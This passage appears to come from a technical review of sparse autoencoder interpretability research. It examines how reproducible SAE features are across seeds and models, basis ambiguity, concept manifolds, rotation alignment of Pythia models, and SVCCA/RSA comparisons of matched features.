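Earlier research had suggested that SAEs were much more reproducible. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small from different seeds learned similar features, based on a plot of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose say that earlier work on GPT-2, including this paper, found more than 90 percent of features to be shared.

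Paulo and Belrose suggest that their overlap figures are lower than those of Braun and colleagues because the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Size can't explain much, since the earlier dictionary started with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 remained alive, and the Pythia SAEs had 32,768. The SAE type is the more likely explanation, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK when they trained both on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity.

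Gerasimov and colleagues measured the tradeoffs of this stability. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to give good reconstructions at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
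|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 active features, the L1 SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues call this a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

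Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain why some SAEs are more stable. The L1 SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same variance, yet the L1 SAE is far more stable. JumpReLU matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 active features and has a third as many unstable features. In both pairs, the more stable SAE uses more active features, so one could also see this as a trade-off between stability and sparsity.

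Combining features from several training runs can produce an SAE that is both stable and good at reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several SAEs, discarded near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They initialized a new SAE with these vectors and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, the brief training made some features less likely to reappear, which suggests that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction.

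The stability of SAE features across seeds also depends on what the SAE is trained to reproduce. Braun and colleagues trained a second kind of SAE to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities without having to reconstruct the activations. It used the same L1 penalty, but its features differed greatly between seeds. They suggest that many sets of features can lead to the same output by different paths through the later layers. When they also required the later layers' activations to match the original ones, different seeds again produced similar features. An L1 penalty is therefore not enough to make features reproducible if many different sets of features can satisfy the rest of the objective.

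However, Song and colleagues tested seven SAE types on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found that TopK and BatchTopK agreed most between seeds, well above ReLU with L1. One possible reason is that their score averages cosine similarity over all matched features, including the many in their L1 SAE that fired very rarely and matched poorly. They also chose the settings for each SAE type that gave the highest agreement across three runs. The model may matter too, since the experiments that favour L1 all used GPT-2. No study has separated these explanations, so the greater stability of L1 SAEs is well supported only for GPT-2.

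### Why 30, 42 and 75 percent are compatible

The average reappearance rate of 75 percent is the same kind of number as the 30 and 42 percent of Paulo and Belrose. Averaging every feature's chance of a match in one other SAE gives the share of features that two SAEs should have in common. But the three figures come from different experiments:

| | 30% | 42% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
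| Site | Feed-forward layer | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 131,072 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| SAE type | TopK | TopK | TopK |
| Match requires | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | A decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature |

The looser matching rule favours the highest figure, because it accepts every feature that passes the strict rule and some that fail it.

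Dictionary size can't account for the whole gap between 42 and 75 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated text. At layers 4 and 7, 56 and 57 percent of the features were stable, and about 10 percent were unstable. The average must therefore lie between 55 and 89 percent, whatever the rates of the remaining features. Even 55 percent is well above 42 percent, for nearly the same model and the same number of features. The looser rule probably accounts for part of this difference. The site may also contribute, although Paulo and Belrose found no consistent advantage for either site. SAEs on feed-forward layers overlapped more than those on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

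The drop from 42 to 30 percent also has several possible causes. The Llama SAEs have four times as many features, but they were also trained on a much larger model and on different text. All three figures are for TopK SAEs, so SAE type doesn't explain the differences between them, though it does help explain why all three are below the 90 percent reported for L1 SAEs.

### Whether SAEs find the model's own units

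If an SAE recovered the units a model really uses, a second run should recover the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). Retraining from a new seed tests only uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

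One way to test whether a GPT-2 SAE is complete is to copy features into it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the copied feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates information already there. Features whose highest decoder cosine similarity with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary is incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these responds to "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction error is 22 percent higher on inputs where that feature is active than on other inputs.

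Larger dictionaries contain features that are not atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use one. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the two separate features incur a total L1 penalty of 2. A single blue-square feature has an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even though it carries no new information.

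To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke each vector down into about four more general features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The breakdown explains only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

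Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields canonical units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Paulo and Belrose likewise see an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Song and colleagues reply that it is too early to give up on reproducibility. Interpreting features takes a lot of work, and if the next training run produces different ones, researchers have to start again. Researchers who use a feature for tasks such as steering a model or removing a piece of knowledge also assume that the feature is well defined. Song and colleagues argue that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is more useful when its parts are stable. They want researchers to report a consistency score for every SAE. Their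 main evidence that high consistency is achievable is an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

That figure is an average similarity, not a share of recurring features. In one comparison of two runs, 83 percent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83 percent reached 0.7. The result may still be better than Paulo and Belrose's on the same model, but Song and colleagues used SAEs with half as many features and selected the settings for consistency.

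The evidence that similar vectors have similar meanings is stronger. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Consistency depends strongly on how often a feature fires. The rarest features, which fire at most about twice in a million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. An overall score can therefore be high even when rare features, some of which may matter most to a researcher, are unreliable.

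Song and colleagues also argue from a mathematical result. Two dictionaries of d features must be identical, except for the order and scale of their features, if both perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data with at most k features active at a time, and if different combinations of k features within each dictionary never produce the same vector. In a small artificial test that came close to these conditions, with 16 true features and 16 SAE features, TopK recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1.

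Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a particular set of training vectors, whose number is

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

For 16,384 features with 64 active, n is greater than 10³⁶⁰. The GPT-2 SAEs of that size also reconstruct imperfectly, leaving 11 percent of the variance unexplained. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle determine a unique dictionary, but for language models, the measured overlap between seeds is the only evidence of how close SAEs come to finding one.

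The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Two large SAEs that learned the same nine colour and shape combinations would be perfectly consistent, but their features wouldn't be atomic. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws on both positions, advising researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

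## Recurrence of subspaces, and of features up to a rotation

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of a model's activations without having a single feature in common. Suppose one dictionary contains the three directions from the toy network described earlier, A, B and C, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Another contains the same triangle turned by 60 degrees, with directions D, E and F. Their cosines are:

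| | D (1, 0) | E (−0.5, 0.87) | F (−0.5, −0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

No cosine reaches 0.7, so the share of recurring features is zero. Yet both dictionaries can reproduce every point in the plane, because each direction in one is the sum of its two neighbours in the other, for example D = A + C and A = D + E. An activation along D takes two features from the first dictionary or one from the second, while an activation along A takes one from the first or two from the second.

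If the activations cluster along A, B and C, the first dictionary is sparser, and training should tend to find it from any seed. If they spread evenly around the plane, the two dictionaries are equally good, and which one the SAE learns depends on its starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity, meaning that different runs find the same region of the activation space but use different axes for it.

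Such disagreement is limited in a plane. With four evenly spaced directions instead of three, each direction is within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary under any rotation, so their cosine is at least 0.71, which counts as a match. Higher dimensions allow more disagreement. In four dimensions, a dictionary made of four perpendicular axes and their opposites can be rotated so that none of its new directions has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the original ones.

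### Where the unstable features lie

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for basis ambiguity in their 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. They first asked whether unstable features occupy a smaller part of the 768-dimensional space than stable ones. For each group of features, they put the decoder vectors into a matrix and calculated its singular values σ, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they computed the effective rank:

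$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 2. If one of the two is nine times the other, it is about 1.4, because the vectors barely use the second direction. Small groups of vectors tend to have a lower effective rank, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared samples of equal size:

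| Features that reappear in | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of SAEs | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable features therefore occupy a smaller but still sizable region. The difference between the groups matters more than the values, because even random directions would score somewhat below 1 in samples of limited size.

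They then tested whether the region is the same in every SAE. They took the r directions along which one SAE's unstable features extend furthest, and calculated how much of another SAE's unstable features lies within them:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s \rVert^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert^2}$$

X_s contains the unstable decoder vectors of SAE s, and P_a(r) projects each vector onto the span of the r directions from SAE a. For the two triangles, the result is 1 with r = 2, although none of their features match. In the GPT-2 SAEs, directions from another seed captured the unstable features almost as well as the SAE's own directions did.

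Comparing with the SAE's own directions is essential because large subspaces overlap by default. On average, r random directions capture r/768 of a vector's squared length, so 450 of them would capture 59 percent. If each of two SAEs has features that span all 768 dimensions, their subspaces overlap completely, whatever the features are.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a decoder vector alone whether a feature is unstable. It did about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the SAE it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the cut-off for instability. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a recognisable region that recurs across seeds, though the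 errors suggest that it overlaps with the region of the other features. This makes it less likely that unstable features share a region simply because all decoder vectors favour certain directions.

### A synthetic model of basis ambiguity

To check that a shared low-dimensional region can make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds.

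The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. The features for the plane matched the true features less well and reappeared in only about 25 percent of runs, but the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces. The pattern was the same for other choices of sparsity and of the shared region's dimension.

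Differences in the axes chosen within the plane probably don't explain all of the low recurrence rate. Two directions in the plane match if they are within 46 degrees of each other, so a random direction in the plane matches a given one 25 percent of the time, and at least one of five random directions matches it 77 percent of the time. If each SAE devoted 20 features to the plane, almost all should reappear under the nearest-neighbour rule used for GPT-2. The low rate suggests that many of these features lie partly outside the plane. Three or four features are enough to cover a plane, which would leave the others free to represent different mixtures in each run.

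The true features were still recoverable from the data. When an activation contains one of the 20 plane features, g, along with several generic ones, the SAE gets the generic features right but represents g with a different feature, ĝ. Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation and adding ĝ back leaves approximately g. Gerasimov and colleagues collected many such vectors, sorted them into 20 clusters and replaced the SAE's unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres. The new vectors were much closer to the true features. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors didn't improve explained variance. But it shows that an unstable SAE feature can represent a definite feature that the SAE failed to isolate.

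Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic model identifies one sufficient mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The synthetic region is also much smaller, with 2 of 32 dimensions, while GPT-2's unstable features extend over roughly 450 to 500 of 768. Those dimensions could consist of many small regions, such as 200 separate planes, but the tests treat all unstable features as one group and so can't distinguish this from one large region.

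### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may not have a natural set of axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts whose values vary continuously or form a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for temperatures, years and colours also lie on curved shapes, with similar values next to each other. Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly too, so the model seems to use these shapes.

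An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use a small group of features that span the surrounding subspace and are all available for every point. For a circle in a plane, these might be two perpendicular directions and their opposites. Or it can tile the manifold, with each feature responding to one stretch of it. In both cases, different sets of features can describe the same circle, because one can rotate the directions together or shift the boundaries between tiles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore give different but equally valid dictionaries.

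They prove that an idealised sparse decoder captures a manifold if the dictionary contains k features that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and no two features in the dictionary have a cosine with an absolute value of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is one third. Dictionaries like the two triangles fail the cosine condition, because any three directions in a plane include two whose cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.5. The theorem concerns the span of the k features and doesn't require every run to choose the same axes within it.

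In practice, SAEs seem to mix the two methods. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the number of features needed to reconstruct a manifold was well above the dimension of the surrounding subspace. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, allowing too many active features spread each shape over redundant features. This fits the finding that TopK SAEs become less reproducible as k rises.

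The evidence that manifolds cause instability is indirect. Bhalla and colleagues propose manifolds to explain earlier results, but their comparisons on Llama vary the SAE's type, size and sparsity rather than its seed. A circle alone would not produce much instability under the usual threshold, because four or more evenly spaced tiles always have matches above 0.7. Shapes that extend through more dimensions are more plausible causes.

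If the axes aren't in the data, they may come from the SAE's design. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK SAEs divided the days-of-the-week space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that every SAE builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts the SAE can detect. Two runs of the same SAE type share those assumptions, so a feature could recur because both runs divided a continuous shape by the same rule.

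To compare dictionaries fairly, researchers would need to match groups of features, but decoder cosines may not identify those groups. Features that together capture one manifold may be perpendicular to each other, and features that tile distant parts of it may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which features tend to fire together or exclude each other. For three known manifolds, with three features each, this grouped the features more clearly than decoder cosines did. This test covered only nine features, but the method also found a group they had not looked for, related to measurement error in scientific texts.

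### Aligning separately trained models

Two SAEs on one model differ in their axes within certain regions, whereas two separately trained models may have different axes throughout the residual stream. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that models trained from different seeds have nearly the same activations apart from a rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, also summarised the preprint in the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*.

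McCann estimates the rotation by orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Both models process the same text, which gives two matrices of activations, A₀ and A_N, with one row per token and the average subtracted. The method finds the orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, that brings the second set of activations as close as possible to the first:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert$$

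The best-fitting rotation is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of A_NᵀA₀. Suppose the first model's activations on two tokens are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second model's are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn aligns them exactly. If the second model's activations were (0, 2) and (−3, 0), no rotation could align them exactly, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. A good fit by rotation is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a good fit by a map that can stretch the space freely.

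McCann tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and on a two-layer toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. An SAE trained on one seed processed the activations of the others, first as they were and then after the rotation. McCann measured both the explained variance and how well each SAE feature's activations on the two models correlate across tokens. The ranges below are for sites inside the toy model and for the sites measured in Pythia-70m:

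| | Toy transformer | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, unaligned | Negative throughout | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean feature correlation, unaligned | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Mean feature correlation, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

A negative explained variance means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation. One would expect this if the encoder reads the wrong directions. A reconstruction that varies as much as the activations but is uncorrelated with them has an explained variance of −1. After a single rotation, the same SAE works well without retraining. In Pythia, the recovery is best in the middle layers and weakest just before the first layer.

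The recovery is stronger evidence about the space as a whole than about individual features. In the toy model, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations give an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, so most of the recovery could come from aligning the directions in which activations vary most. The feature correlations are a more specific test, and because only one SAE is involved, differences between SAE training runs can't lower them. In Pythia, the rotation raises these correlations from near zero to an average of 0.25 to 0.44, and 15 to 51 percent of features exceed 0.5, depending on the site. The models therefore share much of their geometry, but many of the SAE's features respond differently in the second model even after alignment.

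### Why the decoder cosines were already high

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder vectors, apparently without first applying the rotation R. At intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Matches this close are hard to reconcile with the rotation.

If the two residual streams differ by a random rotation, such high cosines should be impossible for features learned from the activations. An SAE with eight times as many features as dimensions has 4,096 features here, so by the earlier formula the best match between unrelated directions should have a cosine of about 0.18. Rotating a model's activations rotates both the directions that a decoder needs and those that an encoder reads, so both should stop matching. This conflicts with McCann's conclusion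 that the decoders align while the encoders don't.

A shared SAE seed could explain the high cosines. If all the SAEs started from the same random weights and training moved their decoder vectors only a little, the vectors would match each other regardless of what the models had learned. The paper doesn't give the SAE seeds, but it reports training on 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256), compared with 8 billion for the main SAEs of Paulo and Belrose. Other researchers have also found that reconstruction can appear to have converged before the decoder vectors have moved far. McCann has released the code, so others could repeat the comparison with different SAE seeds and with the decoder vectors rotated by R. Until then, the high cosines are not good evidence that features recur across models.

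### How random the rotation is

McCann's claim that R is indistinguishable from a random rotation rests mainly on two tests. One measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place:

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

For a random rotation, the trace tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero, so the distance should be close to √(2d), or 32 for d = 512. The measured average is 31.99. McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles by which it turns different planes, have the distribution expected of a random rotation.

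These two tests can't prove that the rotation is random. A matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place, and the last to the front, is completely regular, yet it also has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann does rule out simple reorderings of the coordinates, because R is about as far from the nearest one as a random matrix would be, but other regular patterns remain possible. For the recurrence of features, how well the models agree after alignment matters more than whether the rotation is random.

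In the forum post, McCann asks for scrutiny of the randomness claim especially, and says the account would be wrong if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between two models with more than 10 billion parameters. The largest model tested has about 70 million. A search found no independent replication or published criticism. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, before using them on another model. The Pythia experiments show that unrotated vectors transfer badly, but McCann lists the benefit of rotating them as a prediction.

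### What a shared subspace implies about single features

If two dictionaries cover the same plane, any operation on the whole plane has the same effect with either dictionary. For example, removing the part of the activation (1, 0) that lies in the plane leaves zero in both cases. But the effect of removing a single feature depends on the dictionary. The second dictionary represents this activation as D alone, so removing D leaves zero. The first represents it as A + C, so removing A leaves C, which is as long as the original activation. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the plane matters to the model, but a claim about the effect of D would depend on which SAE had been trained.

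Similarly, if a feature's subspace recurs but the feature does not, one can look for an explanation of what the whole group of features represents and expect it to apply to another run.

A recurring subspace also doesn't show whether the model has individual features there. The synthetic plane contained 20 definite features that the SAEs failed to isolate, while a circle with evenly spread values has no preferred axes. SAE features can be unstable in both cases, so researchers need evidence beyond the subspace overlap to distinguish them, such as whether activations cluster along particular directions.

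The evidence also covers only some of the features that fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the 9.8 percent of GPT-2 features that almost never reappear. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, two Llama 3 8B SAEs failed to share about 70 percent of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test those features, so we can't assume that they also span a common subspace.

A successful rotation puts the activations of two separately trained models into one coordinate system, which makes it possible to compare their directions or train a joint dictionary. McCann aligned the weights of toy transformers as closely as possible, but the models' parts were still not interchangeable. The effects of removing components from one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing their counterparts from another. Researchers therefore have to test each SAE feature separately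 to find out whether it recurs across models.

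## SAE features matched across separately trained models

Researchers can compare two separately trained models without aligning their residual streams by training an SAE on each, running both models on the same text and matching features that fire together. A feature may fail to match because the second model lacks it or because that model's SAE didn't learn it.

### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained two single-layer transformers, A and B, that differ only in the model seed. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 feed-forward neurons of each. For every feature in A, they looked for the feature in B with the most strongly correlated activations, leaving out 168 features that never fired and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million. The median best correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. The comparison somewhat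 favors the features, because each had about 4,000 possible partners and each neuron had only 512.

Some features may correlate poorly because the two dictionaries divide the same concept differently. In model A, a dictionary of 512 features contains one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while the dictionary of 4,096 contains three. One of these fires mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Suppose that A has two features that divide a rare concept's tokens evenly, and B has one feature that covers them all. If the activations are equally strong, each of A's features would correlate with B's at only about 0.7, although both models represent the same concept. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned different features. They give no median correlation for two SAEs trained on model A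 alone, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Features that fire together across the two models can have different effects on the output. Because the models have only one layer, a feature's effect on the logits can be estimated by projecting it onto the vocabulary, as with neurons. The two models' features for Arabic script have an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects across the vocabulary correlate at only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their effects correlate negatively.

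This disagreement is mostly noise. The full stop that comes next in a citation is the only token that both "pone" features strongly promote. Suppose that two features each raise the same token's logit by 5 and change the other 49,999 by small, independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between their effects would be only about 0.05, because the random changes together outweigh the large effect the features share.

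Bricken and colleagues therefore used a score that counts only the token that actually follows:

$$\text{attribution}_{ij} = f_i(t_j)\; v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

Here f_i(t_j) is the activation of feature i on token j, and v is the feature's effect on the logit of the next token in the text. Pairs with similar activations also tended to have similar attributions. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the activation is a factor in the score, so two features that fire on the same tokens both score zero on all the others. The result also depends on the models having one layer. In a deeper model, later layers can use a feature in ways that its direct effect on the logits doesn't capture.

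### From matched pairs to matched geometry

Lan and colleagues ask a different question about larger models. They expect two SAEs to learn somewhat different features, but want to know whether the matched ones have the same arrangement, for example whether features for related words lie close together in both dictionaries. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
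2. Discard pairs with a feature whose five strongest activations include punctuation, a space, a line break or padding.
3. Discard pairs whose features have no token in common among their five strongest activations, and pairs that correlate below 0.1.
4. Remove pairings in which several features share one partner.
5. Put the decoder vectors into two matrices, so that the same row in each belongs to the same pair, and score how alike the matrices are.
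6. Pair the features at random and score them again, to see what chance would produce.

The second step is included because a model gathers information about the preceding words at punctuation marks. One feature may fire on an exclamation mark after a name, and another on an exclamation mark after a word about food. Their top tokens would look alike, but the features would track different things.

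The fifth step uses two scores that don't depend on how either residual stream is rotated. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts with matrices X and Y that have one row for each of n pairs. It decomposes each one, X = U_X S_X V_Xᵀ, and keeps only the columns of U_X that belong to the largest singular values. These columns record where each feature lies along the dictionary's main directions. SVCCA then looks for weights a and b that make the two sides correlate as strongly as possible:

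$$\rho = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(U_X a,\; U_Y b)$$

The method can search for more directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations it finds. Rotating the residual stream changes only V_X, so the score stays the same.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features in each dictionary, ‖x_i − x_j‖, and calculates the rank correlation between the two dictionaries' lists of distances. If the pairwise distances among three features are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.4 in one dictionary and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 in the other, the order is the same and RSA is 1. A high score is harder to reach with RSA than with SVCCA because RSA counts every distance, including those between unrelated features.

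The table gives three of the comparisons made by Lan and colleagues:

| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10 to 30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | not given | not given |
| Gemma-1-2B and its Instruct version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

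The range in the first row is the overall range reported for the main experiments. Across model pairs, middle layers score highest, and the first layer never scores significantly above chance. The Llama result is hard to compare with the others because the two SAEs differ in type and size and the layer is late.

The RSA scores may be low even if the arrangements are similar. Most features in a large dictionary are unrelated and nearly perpendicular, so if their decoder vectors have length 1, the distances between them are all close to √2. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, random unit vectors are typically 1.40 to 1.43 apart. The ranking of such distances is mostly due to chance, and RSA gives these pairs as much weight as the few related ones. Even Gemma-1-2B and its fine-tuned Instruct version score only 0.25.

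### What happens to the other features

An SVCCA score of 0.70 covers only the feature pairs left after filtering, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of features recur. The SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m each have 32,768 features. Filtering out pairs for punctuation and similar tokens leaves 8,170, and removing shared partners leaves 4,796, so the score covers about 15 percent of each SAE's features.

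The percentage of pairs kept also doesn't measure how many features recur, because the filters keep pairs with a correlation as low as 0.1 but drop a feature for commas however well it matches. They discard about half of the pairs even between a Gemma-1 model and its own fine-tuned version. The percentage also depends on how long the SAEs trained. Lan and colleagues typically kept 20 to 30 percent of pairs with public SAEs, some of them trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2 to 4 percent with SAEs they trained themselves on 100 million tokens.

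The SVCCA score also doesn't measure how closely the remaining features match in their activations. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of 0.03. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *Semantic Convergence*, where they applied the method to more layers of the two Gemma-2 models. They paired features greedily, taking the highest remaining correlation each time and using each feature once. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, for layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, while random pairings scored at most 0.034. But the average activation correlation peaked at 0.70 in later layers, 22 of the smaller model and 39 of the larger, and SVCCA scores for layer 39 averaged only 0.37. The best-matching layers therefore depend on whether features are compared by the tokens they fire on or by their geometry.

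### SVCCA with 24 features

Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features with related meanings. They listed keywords for each concept, such as "rage" for emotions, and selected features that had one of these words among their strongest activations. The table shows four groups, two from the Pythia models and two from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The last column, explained below, is not from the paper.

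| Models | Concept | Features | SVCCA | Shuffled | Expected for one random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia | Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemma | Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Canonical correlation would be meaningless for groups this small without the step that discards minor directions. The 24 emotion features have 512 coordinates each in one model and 768 in the other. In either model, a weighted sum of the coordinate columns can usually match any list of 24 numbers, so the method could find a perfect correlation for any pairing, including a random one.

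The shuffled scores suggest that the method discarded almost everything. If it kept a single direction from each dictionary, a shuffled score would be the absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, which averages about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,(n-1)}}$$

This formula gives the last column of the table, and it comes close to every shuffled score. With two directions from each dictionary, the expected score for 228 features would be about 0.08 instead of 0.05. If the scores use only one direction from each dictionary, an SVCCA of 0.83 for emotions would mean that the two groups agree along one main direction, not that their whole subspaces coincide. This is an inference from the scores, and checking the published code could confirm or refute it.

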